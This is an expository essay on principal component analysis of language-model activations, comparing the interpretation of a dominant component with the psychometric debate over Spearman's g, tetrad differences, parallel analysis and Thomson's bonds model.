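# When a dominant principal component in neural network activations reflects one mechanism, and when it misleads

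## Principal components of activations and the claims made about them

A large language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, which the network's layers revise one after another until the last layer predicts the next token. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation, and it usually has thousands of entries. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers stand for. One of its oldest tools is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman used it to follow the internal states of a small recurrent network through a sentence, word by word (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

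One direction often accounts for much of the variation in a network's activations. Researchers tend to name it, for example "honesty" or "sentiment", and treat it as a single variable inside the model. Psychologists have argued over the same kind of inference since 1904, when Charles Spearman inferred a single general intelligence from positive correlations between children's marks in different subjects. A dominant direction can come from one internal variable that drives everything the researcher measured, but it can also come from many separate causes that shift activations in the same direction, from a few extreme values, or from the choice of prompts. Researchers can't tell these apart from how much variation the direction explains.

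### From activations to a first component

Suppose a layer has two neurons and processes four product reviews, two long and two short, with one favourable and one unfavourable review of each length.

| Review | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | After centring | Projection on PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, favourable | 14 | 23 | (2, 11) | 10 |
| Long, unfavourable | 22 | 17 | (10, 5) | 10 |
| Short, favourable | 2 | 7 | (−10, −5) | −10 |
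| Short, unfavourable | 10 | 1 | (−2, −11) | −10 |

Centring means subtracting the average activation, here (12, 12), from every row. The covariance matrix C contains the average products of the centred entries, which are a variance of 52 for neuron 1, a variance of 73 for neuron 2, and a covariance of 36 between them. A direction is a vector w of length one, and an activation's projection on it is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. The variance of the projections along w equals wᵀCw. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction with the largest such variance. It satisfies Cw = λw for the largest possible λ, which is the variance along PC1.

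In the example, PC1 is (0.6, 0.8), with a variance of 100. The only direction perpendicular to it, (−0.8, 0.6), has a variance of 25, so PC1's variance share is 100/125, or 80 percent. Without centring, the leading direction would point almost straight from the origin to the average activation and would hold 94 percent of the summed squares. That share would reflect where the points lie and hardly at all how the reviews differ.

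The projections in the last column track length perfectly and sentiment not at all. A reader could recover sentiment without error from the second component, but it changes the activations less than length does. The same thing happens in real models. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) took differences between the activations of paired words in the lowest layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, and found that the first principal component of these differences mainly encoded how much the words' last tokens differed in length.

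### The difference in means

Another common way to get a direction is to label inputs by whether they have some property, then subtract the average activation of those without it from the average of those with it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes an equivalent method for paired inputs, which averages the differences within pairs. In the example of the four reviews, the two favourable reviews average (8, 15) and the two unfavourable ones average (16, 9), so the difference is (−8, 6), which is the sentiment direction and is at right angles to PC1.

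The result is this clean only because the sample balances length against sentiment. With just the long favourable and the short unfavourable review, the difference in means becomes (4, 22), which contains twice as much length as sentiment. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* that PCA loses a signal that is not dominant, while the difference in means keeps it but mixes in whatever else separates the two classes. They used both methods to find a direction meant to separate correct from incorrect programs in four models of seven to eight billion parameters, and tested each direction by using it to pick the one correct program out of four. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks that call external libraries, the difference in means succeeded 77 percent of the time for one model, Qwen-2.5-Coder, against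 66 percent for PC1 with the same prompts and token positions. The difference in means was also better overall on the other benchmark, but the choice of method explained only 3 percent of the variance in accuracy there, far less than the choice of model.

Researchers also combine the two ideas by running PCA on differences between paired activations. Zou, Phan and colleagues popularised this method in *Representation Engineering* (2023) and called the resulting PC1 a "reading vector". Pairing helps because subtraction cancels whatever the two members share. In the toy example, subtracting each unfavourable review from the favourable review of the same length removes the effect of length and gives (−8, 6). But if every difference is taken in the same order, centring subtracts (−8, 6) from both and leaves no variance for PCA to find. For behaviours such as lying, Zou and colleagues flip the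 sign of every second difference, so that the part common to all the differences remains as variance. The sign of PC1 is arbitrary in any case, since the variance along w and −w is the same, and Ribeiro and colleagues fix it by a majority vote over labelled examples.

### What the 2026 survey says of PCA

Barez and colleagues credit PCA with being fast and stable, and with giving the best possible reconstruction of the data from a given number of dimensions. They object to using it to find features, by which they mean structures in activation space that both predict a concept and causally affect its expression. Much of what matters in a network depends on context and applies to only some inputs, so variance over the whole data set may not reveal it. PCA also forces its directions to be at right angles, whereas features may correlate or overlap. If networks store more features than they have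 dimensions, as is widely hypothesized, the features cannot all be at right angles.

The benchmark results in the survey support the same conclusion. PCA did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts and at changing behaviour. It beat sparse autoencoders in some tests of locating where a network holds a variable, but still generally trailed simple methods that use labels. The survey recommends PCA for small-scale work and as a baseline. These results measure average usefulness across many concepts, so a particular PC1 may still align with something the network uses, although a large share of variance does not guarantee that it does.

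Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the main unsupervised alternative to PCA. An SAE is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, usually several times more than the activation has entries, and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and the use of many directions at once. The directions need not be at right angles, and a rare feature can get its own direction even if it adds little to the total variance. An SAE will therefore often split what PCA presents as one direction into many, but finding this split does not prove it is correct, any more than finding the component did. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that training shows only that the dictionary describes the data sparsely and well, not that it is the only dictionary that would.

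### Four claims about a direction

Researchers can test how a direction affects the model's output by steering or ablation. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, and the researcher observes how the output changes as α grows or turns negative. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction, so that h becomes h − (hᵀv)v when v has length one. Ablating PC1 from the first centred review in the table removes (6, 8) and leaves (−4, 3), the same vector that ablating it from the short favourable review would leave. Later layers then no longer receive the length signal on that axis.

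With these tools in hand, researchers make claims of quite different strength about a dominant component, often in the same vocabulary:

1. The direction summarises the data.
2. One can read the projection as a variable, such as how truthful a statement is.
3. Moving activations along the direction changes the model's behaviour.
4. The direction is one mechanism.

The share of variance along a direction measures how well that direction summarises the sample. Interpreting the projection onto it as a variable, such as truthfulness, also requires that the projection predict that property on new inputs. Zou and colleagues tested a truthfulness direction on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to attract common misconceptions. Across three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat, selecting answers by the models' own probabilities gave an average accuracy of 32 percent. Selecting them by the projection gave between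 57 and 61 percent, depending on the small set of examples used to find the direction. This is good evidence that truthfulness can be read from the activations, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the direction, since a direction can correlate with truth without any later layer depending on it.

Only an intervention can show whether a direction affects a model's behaviour. Joshi and colleagues mention directions that predicted a concept accurately but did not reliably shift behaviour when used for steering. Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of experiment: finding a correlation, manipulating the activity, removing it to see whether performance suffers, and restoring it after removal to see whether performance recovers. The last two are meant to show that the activity is necessary and sufficient.

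None of this shows that there is only one mechanism. Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If editing a layer changes how often the model refuses, a researcher can say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not yet that they have found *the* refusal mechanism. One reason, according to Barez and colleagues, is that an added vector can affect several features at once or produce the behaviour by a route the model does not normally use.

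### One mechanism or an aggregate

The strongest of the four claims requires a definition of "mechanism", which is a broad term. Here, a unitary mechanism is a single internal variable through which all the causes under study affect all the outcomes under study. In a house with one boiler, the water temperature is such a variable. Changing the fuel or the timer setting affects the rooms only through the water temperature, so holding that temperature fixed blocks both effects. An aggregate is a direction to which many separable causes contribute without acting through a shared variable. Socioeconomic status, for example, combines income, schooling and occupation, each of which can affect a person's health in its own way.

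Psychometricians, who study psychological measurement, make a related distinction. *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, a paper on questionnaires meant to measure people's "life history strategy", separates reflective constructs from formative ones. A reflective construct is an unobserved variable that causes people's answers, whereas the researcher composes a formative construct from the measured items.

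An aggregate can be real and useful without reflecting a single mechanism. Socioeconomic status, for example, predicts health even though it combines many factors. An aggregate direction in a language model can likewise serve as a monitor or a control handle, and a researcher who only wants to rank outputs by a single number may need nothing more. But if several causes of dishonest output merely add up along one direction, removing one leaves the rest in place, and a new situation can change their proportions so that the old direction fits badly. With a unitary mechanism, controlling the one variable controls the effects of every cause that works through it. This difference matters a lot for safety work, and the share of variance a component explains is not enough to tell the two cases apart. The definition of a unitary mechanism is also relative to a list of causes and outcomes, since a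 variable can mediate everything in a narrow study and only part of what a wider one includes.

### Persons and tests, prompts and neurons

This problem first arose with Spearman's general factor, which he called g. Scores on mental tests of all kinds correlate positively, a pattern known as the positive manifold. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes how psychologists came to routinely infer that these correlations must be due to some underlying attribute. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes two meanings of g. Psychometric g is the statistical regularity, a first component that typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in human test batteries. Psychological g is a causal entity that would explain why the tests correlate. Several schools of psychologists accept the regularity but deny that the entity exists.

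Spearman's g is strictly a common factor, an unobserved variable assumed to cause the correlations between tests, rather than PC1. *A unified framework of principal component analysis and factor analysis* (2024) locates the main difference in the assumptions, since factor analysis requires a definite model of the data and PCA does not. The factor model of the correlation matrix R is R = A·R_f·Aᵀ + D², where A holds the loadings (how strongly each test depends on each factor), R_f the correlations among the factors, and D² the variance each test shares with no other test. *Statistical methods for analyzing immunosignatures* notes that D² is the only mathematical difference between the two methods. In practice, as *An Overview of Statistical Data Analysis* (2019) explains, PCA works on a correlation matrix with ones on the diagonal, so that all of a test's variance counts. Factor analysis replaces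 the ones with estimates of how much variance each test shares with the others.

Suppose four tests all correlate with one another at 0.5. PC1 then explains (1 + 3 × 0.5)/4, or 62.5 percent, of the variance. A single common factor with loadings of 0.71 reproduces every correlation (0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5) but explains only 50 percent. The extra 12.5 points in PC1 are variance specific to individual tests. With correlations of 0.2, PC1 explains 40 percent and the factor 20 percent, so PC1 looks twice as important. The gap shrinks as tests are added, and with a thousand tests correlated at 0.2 both explain about 20 percent. Activations have thousands of entries, so the difference between PC1 and a common factor often affects the interpretation more than the percentages, except where a few entries have huge variances of their own.

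The argument about g concerns a data table whose rows are people and whose columns are tests. To apply it to language models, researchers have to specify what replaces each. Studies differ on this, even though they share a vocabulary.

Krakauer substitutes models for people and benchmarks for tests. Across 19 models scored on five benchmarks, PC1 explains 90 percent of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) does the same with 156 models and ten benchmarks, and finds one common factor that explains 75 percent. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models score the same texts, so the texts are the observations and the models are the variables. PC1 explains 60 percent of the variation on average and 85 percent for sentiment, where the seven models have almost equal weights and PC1 is in effect the average of their scores.

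Inside a single network, the columns are usually the entries of the activation, and the rows are whatever the researcher chose to vary. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) shows how the choice of rows affects which differences the components capture. The model in this study played a 16-round game with four options. PCA over every recorded activation would have mixed differences between games, layers and conditions, so the study first averaged over games and then ran PCA on 64 rows, one for each pairing of round and option. In work on the Assistant Axis, a main direction of variation among the characters a model can adopt, the rows are prompted roles.

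| Study | In the part of persons | In the part of tests | A large first component means that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman, 1904 | schoolchildren | school marks and sensory tests | children who do well on one tend to do well on the others |
| Krakauer | language models | benchmarks | models that score high on one tend to score high on the others |
| *Same Text, Different Numbers* | texts | scores from seven models | the seven models largely agree about the texts |
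| *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* | pairings of round and option | activation entries | the model's state varies mainly along one line during play |
| Zou and colleagues | contrasting pairs of inputs | activation entries | the pairs differ mainly in one way |
| Assistant Axis | prompted roles | activation entries | the roles differ mainly in one way |

The rows of the table describe different facts, so a finding about one does not transfer to another. Krakauer's 90 percent concerns differences between models, many of which reflect release date, since early models did badly at everything and later ones did well. It doesn't show whether any one of those models contains a general-ability variable. A PC1 over prompts is computed from a single network, so it describes how that network's states differ but not how networks differ from each other.

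Psychologists score every test so that a higher number means better performance, which makes it meaningful that the scores all correlate positively (the positive manifold). Neuron activations have no better or worse direction, and reversing the sign of one neuron reverses all its correlations with other neurons without changing PC1's share of the variance. Something like the positive manifold can appear only when the columns of the data share an orientation, as they do when the researcher measures behaviours (how often the model flatters, deceives or refuses) or readouts trained to point the same way. To find out whether one variable lies behind several behaviours, a researcher therefore has to run PCA on those behaviours, or readouts of them, rather than on raw activations.

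## What a single common cause predicts about correlations

Spearman based his case for g on the pattern of correlations between children's marks in different subjects, as well as on the fact that the marks rise and fall together. *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (Spearman, 1904) compared preparatory school boys' marks in four subjects with their ear for pitch and their musical ability. Classics had the highest correlations with everything else, followed by French, English and mathematics, and this order barely changed from one comparison to the next. The rows of the correlation table were also close to proportional. Classics correlated 0.83 with French, 0.70 with mathematics, 0.66 with pitch and 0.63 with music, while English correlated 0.67, 0.64, 0.54 and 0.51 with the same four. Dividing the classics correlations by the English ones gives 1.24, 1.09, 1.22 and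 1.24. If one common cause lay behind all the scores, these ratios would be equal.

### The one-factor model and its tetrads

Let xᵢ be a person's score on test i, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. Spearman's model is

xᵢ = wᵢg + eᵢ

where g is the common factor (also with variance one), wᵢ is the test's loading, and eᵢ is everything that affects this test alone. The model assumes that the e terms are uncorrelated with g and with each other. Multiplying the equations for two tests and averaging over people gives wᵢwⱼ times the variance of g, plus three terms that average to zero. So the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, rᵢⱼ = wᵢwⱼ.

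With loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the six correlations are

| | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Test 2 | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Test 3 | | | 0.42 |

These tests are the first four in a six-test example from the Personality Project, a teaching site on psychological measurement. There are three ways to split four tests into two pairs. Multiplying the two pairs' correlations for each split gives r₁₂r₃₄ = 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024, r₁₃r₂₄ = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024, and r₁₄r₂₃ = 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024. The products are equal because each contains all four loadings once. The differences between such products are called tetrad differences, and under the one-factor model all are zero.

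With ten tests, the model has only ten loadings to reproduce 45 correlations, so the correlations must satisfy 35 independent constraints. With three tests, there are three correlations and three loadings, which leaves no tetrad to check, but the model can still fail. If test 1 correlates 0.8 with both of the others and they correlate 0.5 with each other, w₁², the share of test 1's variance that comes from the common cause, would have to be 0.8 × 0.8/0.5 = 1.28, but a share cannot exceed 1. *Star graphs induce tetrad correlations* cites Heywood (1931) and Anderson and Rubin (1956) for the full conditions under which latent variables of this kind exist.

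Reversing the sign of one column changes the sign of all three tetrad products, so equal products stay equal. A researcher can therefore check tetrads on neurons, where a positive manifold would mean nothing. The assumption that the e terms are uncorrelated is the weak point, since any second feature that several neurons share will correlate their e terms.

Vanishing tetrads still would not prove that a single cause exists. Carnegie Mellon University's *Factor Analysis* (2013), a set of lecture notes, calls Spearman's inference from the tetrads to a general factor logically fallacious, because other models imply the same equations. Thomson's bonds model, in which each test draws on many independent elements, can also produce vanishing tetrads. Tetrads that differ from zero by more than sampling error do rule out the one-factor model. In Spearman's table, the three products for the four school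 subjects are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. With at most 33 boys, a correlation of 0.7 is uncertain by about 0.1, so the differences between these products could be sampling error.

### Positive correlations are a much weaker prediction

A common factor on which every test loads positively also implies that all the correlations are positive, but so do many other arrangements. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer gives a simple example in Cato Unbound's *The Fundamental Intuition*. In it, performance depends on two unrelated abilities, h and i, and every test draws on some mixture of the two. Having more of either ability never lowers a test score, so no two tests correlate negatively.

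Suppose, for example, that four tests have loadings on h of 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, and loadings on i of 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. The correlation between two tests is now the product of their h loadings plus the product of their i loadings, and the six correlations range from 0.32 to 0.62. The table compares this case with the one-factor example and with a modified version of that example. In the modified version, tests 3 and 4 also share a minor cause that doesn't affect the other tests, which raises their correlation from 0.42 to 0.60.

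| What produces the correlations | r₁₂r₃₄ | r₁₃r₂₄ | r₁₄r₂₃ | Variance share of PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.302 | 67% |
| One factor, plus a cause shared by tests 3 and 4 | 0.432 | 0.302 | 0.302 | 69% |
| Two unrelated abilities | 0.384 | 0.144 | 0.134 | 59% |

In the second row, violating the one-factor model raised PC1's share of the variance. In the third row, two independent abilities produce a first component as large as the g of many real test batteries. Both violations show up in the tetrads but not in PC1's share.

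In all three cases, every test also has a positive loading on PC1. People sometimes offer this as further evidence of a general factor, but it follows from the positive correlations alone, by a result in linear algebra called the Perron-Frobenius theorem. The variance along a direction w is the sum of wᵢwⱼrᵢⱼ over all pairs i and j. If w has entries of both signs, some of the products wᵢwⱼ are negative and, because every correlation is positive, they reduce the sum. Making all the entries positive while keeping their sizes turns those subtractions into additions. A direction with mixed signs can therefore never be the one with the most variance. (Zero entries need a slightly longer argument, with the same result.)

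This also applies to factor analysis. *Factor Models in Statistics* (2015) points out that removing the variance specific to each test changes only the diagonal of the matrix and leaves no negative entries, so the theorem still holds. A general factor in this sense "has to exist, mathematically" once all the correlations are positive and the researcher has decided to fit a factor model. Likewise, if several kinds of misbehaviour in a language model all correlate positively, the fact that they all load positively on one "misalignment" component follows from those correlations and is not a separate finding.

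### How the average correlation sets the variance share

The size of the first component is also close to a restatement of the correlations. Suppose p tests all correlate with one another at r. By symmetry, PC1 weights them equally, so each entry of w is 1/√p. The variance along w is then the sum of all the entries in the correlation matrix divided by p. There are p ones on the diagonal and p(p − 1) entries of r off it, which gives 1 + (p − 1)r. Total variance is p, so the share is

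[1 + (p − 1)r]/p = r + (1 − r)/p

For ten tests that all correlate with one another at 0.3, PC1's share of the variance is 0.3 + 0.07, or 37 percent. Each of the other nine components has 7 percent, so PC1 stands out on a plot even though any two tests share only 9 percent of their variance. As tests are added, PC1's share falls towards the correlation r.

When the correlations differ, the same formula with the average correlation in place of r gives a minimum for PC1's share of the variance, because PC1 has at least as much variance as the equally weighted direction. This minimum is often very close to the actual share. In the one-factor example above, the minimum is 66.9 percent and the actual share is 67.2 percent. In the example with two unrelated abilities, the two figures agree to within a tenth of a percentage point. Claiming that g explains half the variance in an eleven-test battery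 therefore amounts to little more than claiming that the tests have an average correlation of about 0.45. Krakauer's 90 percent for five benchmarks corresponds to an average correlation of at most 0.875 and provides no information about the tetrads.

### The first component of pure noise

Some direction always has the most variance, even in data with no structure. Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, describe how large this variance gets. If the data consist of n rows and p columns of independent noise with variance one, the true variance is one in every direction, but chance correlations in the sample inflate the largest component. When n and p are both large, its variance approaches (1 + √(p/n))², the upper edge of the Marchenko-Pastur distribution. Dividing by p gives its share of the total variance, (1/√n + 1/√p)².

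For eleven tests and 217 people, the noise share is about 14 percent, compared with 9 percent if chance correlations played no part. The formula is only a rough guide for a table as small as Krakauer's, but it gives 46 percent. A first component with half the variance would be unimpressive there, though 90 percent is well above the noise share. For a hundred prompts and 4,096 activation entries, the noise share is 1.3 percent, so a PC1 with 20 or 30 percent of the variance almost certainly reflects some real structure, though this comparison can't identify what kind.

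Real columns have unequal variances, which the simple formula doesn't account for. Horn's parallel analysis (1965) handles this by building the baseline from the data. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) describes a version in which the researcher shuffles the entries of each column independently, so that each column keeps its values but loses its relation to the others. The researcher does this several times and keeps the original first component only if it explains more variance than the first components of the shuffled tables. The second component is then compared with the second components of the shuffled tables, and so on until one fails. Dobriban and Owen's default is to require the original to exceed all of 19 shuffled tables, which pure noise would do about one time in twenty.

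A very large first component can cause problems for parallel analysis. Shuffling breaks the correlations between columns but preserves each column's variance, including the part that came from the large factor. That part becomes extra noise in the shuffled table, so smaller factors in the real data may not exceed the noise level. Dobriban and Owen call this shadowing, and give overall student ability in educational testing as a typical giant factor. They subtract each accepted factor from the data before testing for the next one. Without that step, parallel analysis can make data look more one-dimensional than they are, which is a problem when testing whether a dominant component stands alone.

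Extreme values also inflate the baseline. Jha (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals*, simulated tables with 2,000 rows, 200 columns and twelve factors. Raising one factor's loadings from 3 to 18 enlarged the leading components of the shuffled tables, and so did replacing normal noise with noise that produces more extreme values. Jha proposes first replacing every entry with its rank within its column, so that a huge value counts only as the highest. This may suit activations, which contain some very large values. But no version of parallel analysis tests for a single cause. It tests only whether the columns are unrelated, so data produced by two unrelated abilities would pass as easily as data produced by one.

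### The case for g as a common cause

Psychologists who think g is a real cause have better arguments than the size of a component. One is that positive correlations between cognitive tests appear wherever people look for them. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* found that all 55 correlations among eleven tests taken by 217 adults in Ecuador were positive and large, with a single underlying factor. Warne and Burningham reanalysed existing data from 31 countries outside the usual Western samples. According to Utah Valley University's *UVU psychology research determines universality of intelligence*, 96.9 percent of the data sets were consistent with general intelligence. The British Psychological Society adds that between three quarters and four fifths of them yielded one factor straight away, and that the first factor explained almost half the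 variance on average, much as in Western samples. It also notes that a general factor in every data set is not necessarily the same factor each time.

Defenders answer that last worry with studies in which the same people take several test batteries. If each battery's g were merely an average of the tests its designers chose, different batteries should give different factors. *Still just 1 g* (2008) describes a 2004 study by Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues in which the g factors of three batteries were completely correlated, and reports a replication with five. Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues (2013), in *Are the general factors from different child and adolescent intelligence tests the same?*, found correlations above 0.95 in three comparisons and of 0.89 and 0.92 in two others.

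I expect a defender to put most weight on this evidence, and it does rule out the view that g is an accident of one battery. It is less decisive about a single cause, because the two unrelated abilities, h and i, could also produce it. If one battery's general factor weights h and i three to two and another's weights them two to three, the two factors would correlate at 12/13, or 0.92. If both batteries weighted h and i equally, their factors would correlate perfectly, even with no single ability behind them.

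Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, list school achievement, job performance, income, health and longevity among the outcomes that g predicts, although they reject the idea of a general ability. Kaufman (2012) found an average correlation of 0.83 between the general factor in cognitive tests and the general factor in tests of school achievement. This evidence does not settle what g is. Defenders would expect a capacity used in almost all mental work to predict this widely, but aggregates such as socioeconomic status also predict well. Genetic studies and studies of brain injury bear more directly on the causes of g.

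### Group factors, and two ways to keep g

The strong prediction fails in practice, because large batteries of varied tests produce tetrad differences too big for sampling error to explain, according to the Carnegie Mellon notes. Spearman had come across an exception in 1904. He compared groups of tests by dividing the average correlation between the groups by the geometric mean of the average correlations within them, a ratio that should equal one if a single factor explains all the correlations. Among 24 village children, judgments of intelligence and tests of the senses correlated at 0.38 on average. The within-group averages were 0.55 and 0.25, so the ratio is 0.38/√(0.55 × 0.25), or about 1.02. But for two Latin exercises and two French ones at the preparatory school, it was 0.59/√(0.66 × 0.71), or 0.86. The Latin exercises shared something that the French ones lacked, and vice versa.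 Spearman concluded that his law held only for reasonably dissimilar activities, and he attributed their correlations to a common function "(or group of Functions)".

Later psychologists, above all Louis Thurstone, added group factors, which affect some tests and not others. One way to include them is a bifactor model, in which each test depends directly on g and on one group factor:

xᵢ = aᵢg + bᵢs + eᵢ

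Here s is the factor for the test's own group, and all the factors are uncorrelated. Two tests from different groups correlate at aᵢaⱼ, and two from the same group at aᵢaⱼ + bᵢbⱼ. If every Latin and French exercise has a loading of 0.77 on g and 0.31 on the factor for its own language, the correlations are 0.59 between languages and 0.69 within a language, close to the values Spearman observed.

In a hierarchical model, g affects each test only through a broad ability, such as verbal or spatial ability. If a test has loading λ on its broad ability and that ability has loading γ on g, the test's loading on g is λγ, and its loading on the part of the broad ability that g does not explain is λ√(1 − γ²). With λ = 0.83 and γ = 0.93, these loadings are 0.77 and 0.31, the same as in the bifactor example. We therefore cannot tell from the correlations between the four exercises whether g acts on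 them directly or only through the two languages. Larger batteries can help, because the hierarchical model requires the ratio of the two loadings to be the same for every test of the same broad ability, while the bifactor model lets it vary.

*Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) describes a wide consensus that abilities form a hierarchy with g at the top. As *More than just 1 g* discusses, tests of acquired knowledge such as vocabulary tend to have the highest loadings on g, yet the broad ability closest to g is fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Both can be true because a test's loading on g is the product λγ. A vocabulary test with λ = 0.9 and γ = 0.8 loads on g at 0.72, while a reasoning test with λ = 0.7 and γ = 0.95 loads at only 0.67. So the variable that loads most highly on a dominant component need not be the best clue to what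 the component is.

Critics and defenders disagree about whether adding group factors rescues g. Conway and colleagues consider the leading hierarchical model an excellent description of how abilities covary and object only when people mistake it for a psychological theory. Turkheimer is more critical, arguing that once a battery needs more than one dimension, picking the largest and naming it g is a convention, like drawing the prime meridian through Greenwich. The hierarchical model does at least show that the disagreement is about what causes abilities to correlate. In the Latin and French example, the two language abilities correlate at γ², which is 0.86, the same as Spearman's ratio. A single cause above them would explain that correlation, but so would many smaller causes that both abilities share.

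## How many separate causes produce one dominant component

Many small causes can produce the correlations of a single factor, even if nothing organises how they combine. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed this in 1914 by simulating mental tests by hand, and published the result in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916). He used a deck of cards to choose which causes each test drew on, and 5,220 dice to set the strengths of the causes and the noise, according to the statistician Cosma Shalizi's *Advanced Data Analysis from an Elementary Point of View* (2025).

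### Thomson's bonds

Suppose the mind contains N independent elements, which Thomson called bonds, each with variance one across people. Test i uses each element with probability pᵢ, which Thomson called the test's richness. A person's score on the test is the sum of their values on the elements it uses.

Test i then uses about Npᵢ elements, and because the elements are independent, its variance is also about Npᵢ. Tests i and j have about Npᵢpⱼ elements in common. Only these contribute to the covariance between the two scores, so the covariance is about Npᵢpⱼ. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the expected correlation:

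rᵢⱼ = Npᵢpⱼ / √(Npᵢ × Npⱼ) = √(pᵢpⱼ)

This is the product of √pᵢ and √pⱼ, so a one-factor model with loadings wᵢ = √pᵢ fits perfectly. If four tests use 81, 64, 49 and 36 percent of the elements, their loadings are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. These are the same loadings as in the earlier one-factor example, so all six correlations are also the same, and all the tetrad differences are zero.

Yet the four tests do not depend on any one variable. All four share only 9 percent of the elements (0.81 × 0.64 × 0.49 × 0.36). Eleven tests that each used half the elements would all share about one element in 2,000.

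The formula gives expected correlations, but the actual ones vary by chance with the elements each test draws. If each test i uses exactly Npᵢ elements, the correlation between tests i and j has a standard deviation of about √((1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)/N) across draws. For tests 3 and 4, that is 0.057 with 100 elements and 0.0057 with 10,000, so a single factor describes the correlations better as the number of separate causes grows. A study of 1,000 people would measure the correlation of 0.42 between tests 3 and 4 with an error of about 0.026, which is too large to detect the deviations expected with 10,000 elements.

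The model depends on the assumption that elements only add to a score. If each element were as likely to lower a score as to raise it, the contributions of the shared elements would cancel on average, and the expected correlations would be zero.

### Simulated and real batteries

Shalizi's essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) reports a modern version of Thomson's experiment. It simulated 1,000 people taking eleven tests, the number in a widely used adult IQ battery. Each test used between 1 and 500 abilities from a common pool of 500, plus between 1 and 500 abilities of its own. There were 2,766 abilities in total, all independent of one another. Three of the pooled abilities contributed to all eleven tests.

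A single factor explained 48 percent of the variance in the scores, with loadings between 0.42 and 0.96. A standard test of whether one factor is enough gave a p-value of 0.71, which is no evidence of a second factor or of thousands of causes.

The algebra predicts all eleven simulated loadings to within 0.03. A test with n pooled abilities and s of its own has variance n + s and an expected loading of n/√(500(n + s)). The first test had 478 pooled abilities and 28 of its own, which gives a predicted loading of 0.95, and its simulated loading was 0.955. The fourth test had 154 and 78, which gives a predicted loading of 0.45, and its simulated loading was 0.465.

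The factor in that first run was stronger than usual. Over 1,000 runs with fresh draws, the factor explained 29 percent of the variance on average, less than the first component of most real batteries. The model can produce a stronger factor if the tests use more of the elements. When no test depends on abilities specific to it, the factor's share of the variance equals the average richness, so a factor that explains half the variance requires tests that use half of all the elements on average.

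Statistical tests do little to distinguish the two models. Shalizi simulated the bonds model 200 times, with 50 people each time, and tested whether a single factor could explain each data set. The p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they would be if a single factor had produced the data, so the test had little or no power to detect that the one-factor model was false.

Psychometricians who favour neither side have reached the same conclusion. In *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009), Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn updated Thomson's model so that it explains existing data as well as Spearman's does. In *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary showed how to fit it to test scores. They call the two models "statistically indistinguishable" but say the models imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

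In the notes *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi suggests looking at the geometry of the scores instead of their correlations. In a one-factor model of four tests, a person's expected scores depend only on g, so everyone's expected scores lie on one line in four-dimensional space. In the bonds model, with more elements than tests, expected scores can lie anywhere in that space. Shalizi is tentative about the idea, partly because noise moves people off the line in both models.

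A sum of many independent elements is close to normally distributed, and a normal distribution is fully determined by its means and covariances. If g and the specific factors are normal too, the two models predict the same distribution of scores. Testing each person many times and averaging would remove the noise, but not Spearman's specific factors, which are lasting abilities that each affect one test. These would move people off the line even if g were real, so the geometric test could work only where everything other than the common factor is measurement error.

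### Whether the bonds are g in pieces

In a commentary on the dispute between Thomson and Spearman, Tredoux (2025) argues that the bonds model threatens g much less than it seems to. According to Tredoux, the richness of each test determines its loading, not chance, and Thomson assumes the richnesses. Tredoux also argues that a bond able to contribute to any test is already a small piece of general ability, so the model assumes g "piecewise" and leaves its nature unexplained.

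Thomson's model also has gaps as an account of thinking. Independent bonds would all have to work on a problem in parallel, but hard problems have steps that depend on earlier ones, and something must divide the work and combine the results. Tredoux notes that Thomson denied that he was describing how the mind physically works, though Thomson later presented the model as the likelier explanation of the correlations.

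The last complaint does not affect the logic. Shalizi also denies that thousands of independent abilities are a serious picture of thought, but a counterexample only has to be possible to show that we cannot validly infer a single cause from a pattern of correlations.

Tredoux is right that the richnesses set the loadings. But the tetrads vanish whatever the richnesses are, as long as each test draws its elements independently of the others. The one-factor pattern comes from the lack of structure in which elements the tests share, and in that sense Thomson was right to attribute it to chance.

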